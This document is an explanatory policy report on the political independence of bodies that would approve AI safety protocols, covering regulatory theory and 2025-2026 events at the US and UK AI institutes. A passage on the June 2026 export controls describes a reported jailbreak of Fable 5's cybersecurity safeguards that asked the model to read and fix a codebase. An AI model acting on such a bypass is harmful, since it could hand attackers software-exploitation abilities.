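# Political independence of bodies that would approve AI safety protocols

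## What would it mean for a body that approves AI safety protocols to be independent?

A safety protocol is a developer's written rules for testing a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day), judging its risks and deciding what safeguards it needs. Developers often call it a safety framework. It typically lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge useful for biological weapons. It also specifies which test results count as warnings, which safeguards each warning requires before release, and who in the company makes the final decision.

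Several proposals would add an approving body, a public or publicly supervised body that would have to consent to the protocol or to a release under it. This body could be an independent commission with several members serving fixed terms. In the classic design, a president can remove them only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. It could instead be an executive agency, whose head takes directions from a president or minister and can be dismissed over a policy disagreement. This distinction is a start, but it is too coarse for judging a particular design.

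### From a company's rules to a public decision

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes the arrangement that these proposals most resemble. Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had mines, drug factories and company accounts in mind. The government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances. Citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment, and a regulator either approves the rules or returns them as too weak. The company then pays for its own inspectors, while the regulator's staff mainly check that those inspectors are independent and tough. If managers overrule the inspectors, the company's compliance director must tell the regulator or face criminal liability. Breaking the approved rules is also punishable by law. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) summarizes the idea as a system in which firms write the rules, a public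 authority ratifies them, and the state enforces them when the firm's own enforcement fails.

An AI developer would first submit its protocol and supporting evidence. Technical staff at the approving body would then assess whether the tests could detect the abilities they target and whether the safeguards would hold against a determined user, which they could hardly do without access to the models. The body would approve the protocol, refuse it or send it back. It might attach conditions to an approval, such as a further outside test or a limit on who gets the model first. The approval would also need revisiting, since AI models change faster than mines do, and Braithwaite wanted every firm to start rewriting its rules as soon as a new threat appeared.

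US mine-safety officials told Braithwaite that they could approve most company plans for roof supports, dust and ventilation in a couple of person-days. About 90 per cent of the dust plans were standard questionnaires that the company had filled in. An innovative plan could take up to thirty person-days. AI protocols would presumably be more like the innovative plans, because few protocols exist and the methods for testing them are unsettled.

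Some current proposals would require a separate decision for each release. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a scheme from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Companies would submit their models up to thirty days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

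Either version gives one office a decision that others have reason to try to influence. A general rule binds every firm, so a politician who wants to help one company has to loosen the rule for its rivals too. But an approval concerns a single company, often with a finished product waiting, and a few weeks' delay may be worth a great deal to a competitor. The office can therefore be pressed to refuse approval as easily as to grant it.

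Braithwaite saw an advantage in company-specific rules setting no precedent: the regulator could let one firm drop an outdated test without other firms demanding the same. But the lack of precedent also weakens an office under political pressure, because its officials cannot refuse a favour to one firm by saying they would have to grant it to every firm.

To prevent cosy deals, Braithwaite wanted the legislature to set minimum standards that no approval could undercut, such as a non-negotiable national limit on coal dust. Such standards would be harder to set for AI because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. A statute could fix some limits but would leave much of the decision to officials' judgement, so protecting those officials from pressure matters more.

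### The parts of independence

Independence is easier to check as a set of separate questions: who appoints the decision-makers and for how long, who can remove them and on what grounds, who can give them instructions, where the body's money comes from, who controls its staff, whether it may publish without permission, and who can overturn its decisions. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, surveyed US federal statutes for a similar list of features, and their findings show how much independence depends on details that are easy to miss.

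A body's independence depends partly on how its members are appointed. A president may choose them alone, may need the Senate's consent, or may share the choice with Congress, as with the Commission on Civil Rights, where the president and Congress each named four of the eight members. About half of the multi-member agencies in the survey also had a rule on party balance. Such a rule slows a president who wants to fill a commission with allies, but a president has little reason to hurry a nomination for a seat reserved for the other party, and studies of two agencies found longer vacancies for that reason.

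A long term protects a member's independence most when it outlasts the president who appointed them, because that president cannot reappoint them. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered fourteen-year terms. But long terms also give members more time to grow close to the industry they oversee.

For-cause protection is the rule that an official may lose the post only for stated faults. The usual American wording is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It makes a dismissal more conspicuous and gives the official something to take to court. It was never a wall, though. When Datla and Revesz wrote, the Supreme Court had not said what the three faults meant, and earlier research that they cite found that commissioners generally went quietly when a president asked them to resign. (Whether Congress can still grant this protection is a separate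 question, on which the Court's *Slaughter* ruling of June 2026 bears directly.)

A body whose members are hard to dismiss may still be subject to instructions. Many American scholars accepted that a president could impose procedures on an independent agency, such as consultation or a cost-benefit statement, but not dictate the outcome. Datla and Revesz doubt that this distinction holds, because procedures are themselves a means of control. Their doubt is relevant to AI approvals, since a duty to consult three other departments before approving a protocol could hold up a release about as effectively as an order to refuse it.

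Budget arrangements can make an agency more independent of the president. In 1972 the Consumer Product Safety Commission became the first US agency with the right to send its budget request to Congress and the president at the same time, so that Congress could see the agency's original request. President Nixon signed the law but protested against the provision. Congress went further with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. As the American Constitution Society's *SEILA LAW LCC v. CFPB and the Persistent Myths of Presidentialism* explains, Congress gave the bureau a single director with a five-year term, for-cause protection and funding that did not depend on direct appropriations. But an agency outside the president's budget may also lose the president's support for its funding. One study that Datla and Revesz cite found that regulatory agencies under presidential control had average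 budget increases of 12 per cent between 1970 and 1976, against 5 per cent for independent commissions.

Control of staff can undo much of the independence that fixed terms provide. In most US commissions, the chair manages the staff and sets the agenda. The president can usually demote the chair at will, even where the chair keeps a protected seat as a member, and so may still decide who runs the commission day to day without being able to remove any of its members.

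An approving body's freedom to publish gets less attention than it should. Under a standing White House circular, US agencies must clear testimony and comments on legislation with the president's budget office unless a statute exempts them. An approving body would need more than an exemption from that rule, which concerns what reaches Congress. It would also need to be free to publish its test results and its reasons, so that outsiders could notice an approval that did not fit the evidence.

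Independence also depends on who can overturn the body's decisions. A statute might give that power to a minister or only to a court. Even a court-only rule leaves room for political influence, because most US agencies in the survey could not litigate for themselves and relied on lawyers from the Justice Department, which answers to the president. If a company sued over a refused protocol and won, the department could choose not to appeal, and the refusal would stay overturned without anyone having instructed the approving body.

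### A scale of agencies

Lawyers long classified US agencies as either independent or executive, and most treated for-cause removal protection as the dividing line. Datla and Revesz tested this by checking 81 agencies for seven features: removal protection, fixed terms, a multi-member structure, party balance, the right to litigate, direct communication with Congress on budgets and legislation, and the power to decide cases through formal hearings. Only 23 had removal protection in their statutes. The other 58 included the Federal Communications Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets. Nearly everyone called both agencies independent.

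The remaining features did not consistently occur together either. All 23 agencies with removal protection had heads on fixed terms, but so did roughly half of the others. Four of the 23 had a single head. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and is an obvious comparison for a body that approves AI safety protocols, had removal protection but no litigation authority of its own. The Environmental Protection Agency had no removal protection but could bring a few kinds of cases itself. No single feature appeared in every agency that people considered independent.

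Datla and Revesz conclude that agencies range from more to less independent, and that a president may therefore do anything within his constitutional powers with respect to an agency unless Congress has forbidden it by statute. Some courts had instead read restrictions on removal into statutes that contained none, reasoning that Congress must have meant an agency structured like a commission to have them. Whichever reading of the older statutes is right, anyone drafting a new one has reason to state the body's protections explicitly, because a court may not infer them.

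The scale is limited because it counts features without weighting them, even though Datla and Revesz rate the power to hold formal hearings as one of the weaker signs of independence. An approving body with six protections might be less independent than one with three well-chosen ones if the president could dismiss the first body's head just before a decision.

### Independent of whom, and in practice or on paper

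All of this concerns independence from government. Independence from industry is separate and depends on who pays for the body, who sits on its board, where its staff worked before and hope to work next, and whether it can access a model without the developer's permission.

The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads, had the first kind of independence on paper but, by one influential account, lacked the second in practice. Its five commissioners served staggered six-year terms under a removal clause. No more than three could come from one party, and none could work for a railroad or own a stake in one. Datla and Revesz cite a 1952 article in which the political scientist Samuel Huntington blamed the commission's troubles in Congress on its capture by the railroads. A regulator is captured when its decisions steadily bend towards the interests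 of those it regulates.

That case also shows the difference between formal independence, meaning what the law guarantees, and actual independence, meaning how freely a body decides. A body can also have more actual independence than formal independence. No clause in the SEC's statute limited the president's power to remove commissioners, but presidents behaved as if one did. A Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator who was then an employee of the Treasury, once ignored a presidential directive and got away with it, in part because the law obliged the president to give Congress reasons for removing him. Actual independence like the SEC's rests on presidents' habits, which a president can abandon without asking Congress.

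Agencies under presidential control often act freely partly because presidents are busy. Datla and Revesz argue that a president can find out about, and try to influence, only a small and politically salient set of decisions. This is realistic, and reassuring for most regulators. But a body that approves the protocols of frontier AI developers would make few decisions, and those would be expensive and widely reported. It could not count on being overlooked, so it would have to rely more on legal guarantees.

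### What the US and UK institutes are

Neither of the two best-known government AI testing bodies approves anything. The US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article that uses the institute's previous name, CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, no statute codifies its responsibilities, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to heed it. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page revised in September 2026, describes the agency's work in the field as research, testing, guidelines, standards and best practices, and does not mention approval.

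CAISSI has no statute that gives its director a fixed term or limits the grounds for dismissal. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, nevertheless calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* more accurately calls it "a Commerce Department unit". A body inside a department can be independent. The Interstate Commerce Commission began within the Interior Department, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had a removal clause while belonging to the Department of Energy, but in both cases a statute supplied the independence. When CAISSI's director resigned in July 2026, the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Associated Press story also describes a request that CAISSI officials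 report informally to a White House office, which would be odd for a legally independent body.

A bill before Congress in mid-2026 would write the institute's present tasks into law, and Transformer expects this to help insulate it from politics. It probably would help a little, because abolishing the institute would then take another act of Congress. But a statute that lists tasks does not by itself settle who can dismiss the director or stop a report, and an approving body would be most exposed to political pressure on those points.

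The UK AI Security Institute is likewise an office within a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Transformer notes that it too lacks direct regulatory powers. But it seems to have more influence than its American counterpart. It feeds its findings into regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. This influence comes from being close to government, which helps the institute advise but would be a problem if it had to approve safety protocols and might need to refuse something a prime minister wants.

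Outside evaluators also depend on the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that they now get access to frontier models at each developer's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A developer that disliked the last round of tests could therefore refuse access for the next one.

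## What did political leaders do to the US and UK AI institutes from 2025?

A minister or cabinet secretary can rename an office inside a department, rewrite its tasks or replace its head without the legislature's approval. The US and UK governments have both used some of these powers since the start of 2025, the US far more.

### New names and new tasks in Washington

The US institute began in November 2023 under President Biden's executive order on AI, which any later president could revoke. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, President Trump signed an order revoking Biden's AI directives within a week of returning to office in January 2025. The institute stayed open, but it had lost the presidential order that supported it and had no basis in statute.

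In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to rename the US institute. One of Axios' two unnamed sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days after the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

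The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives Lutnick's reasons and the new task list. He complained that national security had been used as cover for "censorship and regulations" for too long, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint fits the institute poorly, because the institute had worked through voluntary agreements and had no power to limit anyone.

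The table below compares the two remits. The left column relies on press summaries of the old institute's work, mostly from Investing News Network, and the right column follows the department's own text.

| | Institute under Biden | Center from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Standards for transparent, robust and reliable AI models | Evaluating and enhancing US innovation while keeping systems secure to national security standards |
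| Risks to assess | AI risks in general | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Written output | Safety benchmarks | Security guidelines and best practices, and help with voluntary industry standards |
| Outside partners | A consortium on responsible AI development | Developers and evaluators, under voluntary agreements |
| Foreign AI | No separate task in the summary | Adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence |
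| Work abroad | International engagement | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments |

Journalists disagreed about how much this changed. FedScoop thought the body's primary role appeared "more or less the same", whereas Investing News Network saw a sharp departure from Biden's approach. FedScoop seems right about the daily work, since the body kept testing models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements. But the purpose of that work no longer included transparency and reliability, and it now included defending American companies against foreign rules.

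An instruction to enhance innovation may matter little to a testing office, because a test for skill at cyberattacks is much the same whoever commissions it, but it would matter a good deal to an approving body. Officials deciding whether a company's safeguards are good enough for release would find it awkward to work under such an instruction, and a company with a delayed product could cite it against them. Some members of Congress see a similar conflict in the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that lawmakers had considered moving the institute to the Department of Energy, War or State for this reason.

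Lutnick could replace the institute's purpose by issuing a press statement because Congress had never set that purpose in law. If a statute had listed the institute's tasks, he could still have changed the emphasis among them, but he could not have removed any.

A second renaming, in autumn 2026, was cosmetic, unlike the one in 2025. In late September, Trump signed an order telling departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The institute's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place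 of "AI". About the only other difference is that the page now names "NIST staff", rather than one of NIST's laboratories, as the partner in work on standards.

### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director in April 2026 and left after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House asked Burns to resign after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

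The accounts agree that Burns left within days and that the White House wanted him gone, but the motive is less certain. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from June 2026, says only that some officials felt the request stemmed from the feud with Anthropic. Transformer also describes hostility to the company as part of the explanation. None of these accounts quotes an official giving the reason on the record.

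The administration does not seem to have been applying a general rule against appointing developers' former employees. Transformer names Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, as the institute's head of AI safety, and he was still there in July. The comparison is imperfect because a director's post is more sensitive than a technical one. There is a respectable argument for keeping a developer's former employee from running the office that tests the developer's models. The Interstate Commerce Commission's ban on ties to railroads served the same purpose, and nobody would call that rule political interference. But a rule about past employment would have to exist before the appointment and apply to every developer's former staff.

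Burns had neither a fixed term nor for-cause protection. With both, the White House would have had to state a fault to remove him, and it is hard to see which of the usual three grounds could have applied after four days. However, a removal clause does not protect a director who agrees to leave, as protected commissioners generally have, and MeriTalk counts Burns's departure as a resignation. A public confirmation hearing might have been a better safeguard in this case, because senators would have raised the Anthropic job before he started and the administration would have had to accept or reject him openly.

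His successor was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, who resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the departure to MeriTalk. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the administration has not said why he left. Earlier that month, the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a scheme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, without naming the institute as a participant. Nothing in the public record connects the two events, so Fall's resignation should not count as evidence of pressure.

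In November, Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was still filling the vacancy as the institute's acting director, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. If the institute had been approving AI safety protocols, its hardest decisions would have been up to someone who, for months, also had a much larger agency to run and had no fixed term as director.

### The halt in publication

In early May 2026 the institute announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. A day earlier, the New York Times had reported that the White House was considering an order on vetting models before release, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). One option would have put the National Security Agency, the National Cyber Director's office and the director of national intelligence in charge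 of the reviews.

The announcement disappeared from the website later that month. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed it without explanation. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said that White House officials had told the institute to take it down while they completed the order.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Within about a week, according to the same sources, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the order. Testing continued inside the government. A White House spokeswoman said on the record that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but the story does not quote her confirming or denying the account. Transformer and the Associated Press also report the halt, but the account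 of who ordered it and why comes from the Journal's sources.

Those sources gave more than one motive. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in model evaluation. This concern is serious, since a detailed public report on how a model carries out cyberattacks could help an attacker. Some officials also saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over the testing, and complained that the new order gave another group work the institute was already doing. Both motives may have played a part. The difficulty of telling them apart is itself a problem, because a government can cite national security to protect the public or to suppress an embarrassing report, and people who never see the report cannot tell which it is doing.

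The institute did not stop publishing entirely, though the Associated Press wrote in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's page for the institute lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported halt. NDTV had already mentioned this assessment in July, along with one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model.

A complaint from Congress in August also alleged less than a total stop. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why the institute no longer published information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The committee Democrats' press release, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), linked the gap to the institute's lack of permanent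 leadership. Khanna was asking about work that Lutnick himself had assigned to the institute, whose task list includes malign foreign influence.

Most likely, the institute could still publish reports on Chinese models, though these contained less than before, while its findings on American models stayed inside the government. This is an inference from one assessment and one letter. Part of the pattern also has an innocent explanation, since anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, so a report on it reveals less than a report on an unreleased American model would. But if the pattern is real, it would be worse in an approving body than complete silence, because the public would see the faults of foreign products and have to take domestic ones on trust.

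The administration broke no rule by halting the reports. The 2025 task list requires the institute to lead evaluations and assessments, including unclassified ones of national security risks, but does not require it to publish the results. An approving body would need a duty to publish as well as the freedom to do so, perhaps with a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker. Who applies the exception would also matter, because if the National Cyber Director decided what was too dangerous to publish, the body would be in the same position as the institute was in June.

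The government also kept details of the later arrangements secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalized its voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the National Cyber Director's office had declined to produce key documents about it. The office had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Outsiders therefore could not tell how the new process differed from the institute's old one or whether it was stricter.

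Not all the companies welcomed the institute's decline. OpenAI discussed its importance with administration officials and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. A developer might value competent testers, and it might also prefer a small, familiar civilian office with no power to refuse anything over security agencies that could delay a release.

### Letters from Congress and a line to the White House

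The Associated Press overstates the response when it writes that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Khanna's letter of 13 August came from the minority side of one committee. Five Democratic senators had written ten days earlier, but MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* shows that they were asking about limits on access to advanced models, not about the institute's reports. The institute also had some Republican support. In June, Senator Budd (2026) praised its research as good for American competitiveness in a letter that he copied to Lutnick, Bessent and the White House chief of staff.

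Such letters have little force if a department ignores them. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). That document does not mention the institute, so it does not show what happened to Khanna's questions. Khanna had to send them to Lutnick because the institute had no recognized right to speak for itself, and members of a minority party cannot compel an answer alone. If a statute had given the director the right to report directly to Congress, Khanna could have asked the people who ran the tests.

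In November, ABC News reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of ongoing conversations and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions but pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force, a group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. The claim is therefore less well supported than the reports of Burns's removal or the publication halt, and it does not show that staff complied with the request.

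If the report is accurate, the troubling part is that the arrangement is informal. The president already has authority over the Commerce Department, and with a formal order moving the institute, Congress and the companies would at least have known who was responsible. Under an informal arrangement, the commerce secretary remains answerable for the institute on paper while somebody else may be directing its work. Critics in the Associated Press story fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president might bring the institute more prominence and money. They have a point, since even an independent testing office is not much use if nobody listens to it.

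An approving body would gain much less from that closeness, since its decisions would already have legal force. It would benefit more from a rule that anyone who wants to influence a pending decision must do so in writing and on the public record.

### Money and staff

The institute was short of money before the events of 2026. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, about $5 million of which comes from a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan is from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government.

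Congress seems to share responsibility with the White House for the shortage. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that the institute would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to write the institute into law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year. But when lawmakers tried to add money to a bill that summer, a House rule prevented them from exceeding the appropriations committee's $20 million ceiling.

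Lack of money can unintentionally weaken an institute's independence. A small staff can test only a few models thoroughly and must rely on developers for the rest, and it loses a larger share of its expertise each time someone leaves. Understaffing also makes it easy for the administration to argue for moving the work to a richer agency. A guaranteed budget, or legally required fees from every developer, would remove part of the problem, although fees would give the companies another way to influence the institute.

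### The British institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. "Security" is narrower than "safety" and suits attacks and deliberate misuse better than problems such as a hiring model that treats applicants unfairly. The US government dropped "safety" from its own institute's name nearly four months later, with Lutnick's announcement.

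A change of government explains the American case but not the similar British one. Labour had been in office for seven months when it renamed the UK institute, and was revising the priorities of a body it already ran. Staggered terms protect officials best against a new president who wants to replace a predecessor's choices. They help less against a government that changes its mind while in office. To guard against that, an approving body needs a purpose set in statute and some protection from government instructions.

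Since then the British institute has fared much better than its American counterpart. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, about $90 million (six times $15 million) and $80 million (eight times $10 million), and differ mainly in whether they count the American loan. On Transformer's figures, the British institute has nearly twice as much money per staff member.

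According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American one. This is good evidence that the British institute's testing continued and that its findings reached the companies. It is weaker evidence that the American institute found nothing, because its staff may have reported their results privately, and a government that had stopped them from publishing might not have wanted their findings in a company's document either.

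The British institute has also moved closer to the security services. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. An intelligence background suits the head of an office that tests models for cyberattack skills, but it also ties the institute even closer to government, which would be a liability in a body that approves safety protocols.

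### How much this proves

These events don't directly show what would happen to an approving body, because neither institute approves anything. No company was waiting for Burns's signature when the White House pushed him out, and no release depended on the reports it stopped. An approving body seems likely to face more interference, at least through quiet pressure. The White House intervened in an office whose findings nobody had to act on, and it would have had much stronger reasons to intervene in one that could hold up a product worth billions. One could argue that a body with real power would face less interference, since courts would review its decisions and companies would complain loudly if an official ignored the law.

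Some of what happened was also ordinary democratic government. Voters chose a president whose views on AI differed from his predecessor's, and his commerce secretary published new priorities under his own name. People who preferred the old priorities can campaign for them. An approving body would be, and should be, open to the same kind of change, because how much risk the public will accept from AI is not a purely technical question. The removal of Burns and the halt in publication are harder to defend this way, because they concerned one official and particular findings, and the administration did not publicly explain either as a change of policy.

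Technical testing continued in both countries. Two sources familiar with the American institute told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research much as it had under Biden, and the Journal's sources also said internal evaluations continued. None of these accounts describes an official changing a test result, which is what critics fear. The US administration controlled who led the testers, what they could publish and, if the November report is right, whom they answered to. Political control of an approving body might look similar, with competent staff running honest tests while someone else decides what happens to the results.

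Like the American institute, the British one is an office within a ministry, yet it kept its funding and testing programme and gained influence. Legal weakness therefore does not always lead to interference. The two institutes have fared differently since 2025 more because of what political leaders wanted than because of the institutes' legal position. This is still a poor reason to leave an approving body unprotected, because its security would then depend on ministers continuing to want the same things, and the American institute had also looked secure enough in 2024.

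The American evidence also calls for caution because an administration has little need to control its testers if it can decide to restrict models without them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's newest models. The institute seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer concluded that the institute's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

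## Who decided when Washington held back AI models in 2026?

For 18 days in June 2026, US officials decided who could use two AI models that Anthropic had already released. That month they also asked OpenAI to hold back the public launch of GPT-5.6. In both cases the public had to wait until officials who answer directly to the president agreed to a release. Neither case was strictly an approval, because no statute gave any agency the job of approving AI models, but they are the closest evidence so far of how an executive agency might handle approvals.

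### Eighteen days in June

The two Anthropic models were closely related. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had safeguards that blocked cybersecurity tasks. A jailbreak, or way around such safeguards, could in principle give any Fable user some of Mythos's abilities.

Around Thursday 11 June, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes the next 24 hours as a scramble. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, that scramble ended when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal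 and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic said it could not screen out foreign users at short notice, according to a law firm's note, Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The company shut both models down for everyone that night.

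On 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. Eleven days later, Lutnick partly relented. He wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic described these partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5.

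Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Rasser writes that Fable 5 returned that day, but Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Anthropic as saying it would begin restoring access the next day.

### Lutnick signed, but others seem to have decided

The decision was formally Lutnick's, but he apparently had less influence over it than the people the president listens to. Transformer calls it the outcome of "a war of influence" among those people, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders.

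Transformer also repeats Politico's list of the officials in the discussions. Besides Bessent and Lutnick, it includes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary for industry and security. The other three worked in the White House: staff secretary Will Scharf, deputy chief of staff Richard Walters and policy assistant Walker Barrett. Chris Fall, then director of the US institute, is not on the list. He was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic on the Monday after the order.

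The government probably had its own evidence by then, from the US institute's test days earlier. Anthropic also says it worked with the US government and the UK institute before launch to attack Fable's safeguards. It is unclear from these accounts what the American tests found, or whether anyone compared those results with Amazon's finding before Lutnick sent the letter. Rasser objects that unvalidated private corporate claims could settle a public decision, which he calls "the very definition of capture". That slightly overstates what happened on a single hurried day, since capture is a steady bias, but the claims did go from Jassy to Bessent without passing through the office with the relevant expertise.

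Bessent's part is especially hard to interpret. He received the warning that led to the order, and afterwards he and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Both positions could be reasonable, since an official may want to stop access quickly and then fix the problem quickly. But he had no duty to record what he had learned in between. If senators had wanted to question the person responsible, they would naturally have called Lutnick, who may have been the wrong person.

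### The security case and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter gave no reasons beyond its legal grounds, and the administration had not publicly explained its reasons when Bloomberg reported on the letter. According to the Mondaq note, Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

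The security reasons for the action are still fairly easy to infer. If the jailbreak worked broadly, anyone with access to Fable 5 might have been able to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, and waiting for a full review could have done harm. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is otherwise very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

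Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could find without any bypass. No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities.

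Anthropic had a great deal to lose, so its account of the jailbreak needs outside confirmation, which nobody has published. Its broader argument is more convincing. The company doubts that any developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so withdrawing every model that had one narrow failure would stop nearly all new releases. An approving body would have to decide how much failure to tolerate, and preferably announce that limit before a particular company's product was at stake.

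The licence requirement also suited the risk poorly. Lutnick was using a law designed for technology that crosses borders, and it affected American users only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign ones. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British security team lost access.

Anthropic said it supported giving the government the power to block a model under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

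### A quarrel that obscures the motive

The order came three months into a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Rasser recounts that in March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company wanted to restrict how its models were used. Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would stop dealing with companies that used Anthropic's models. Anthropic sued, and a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026).

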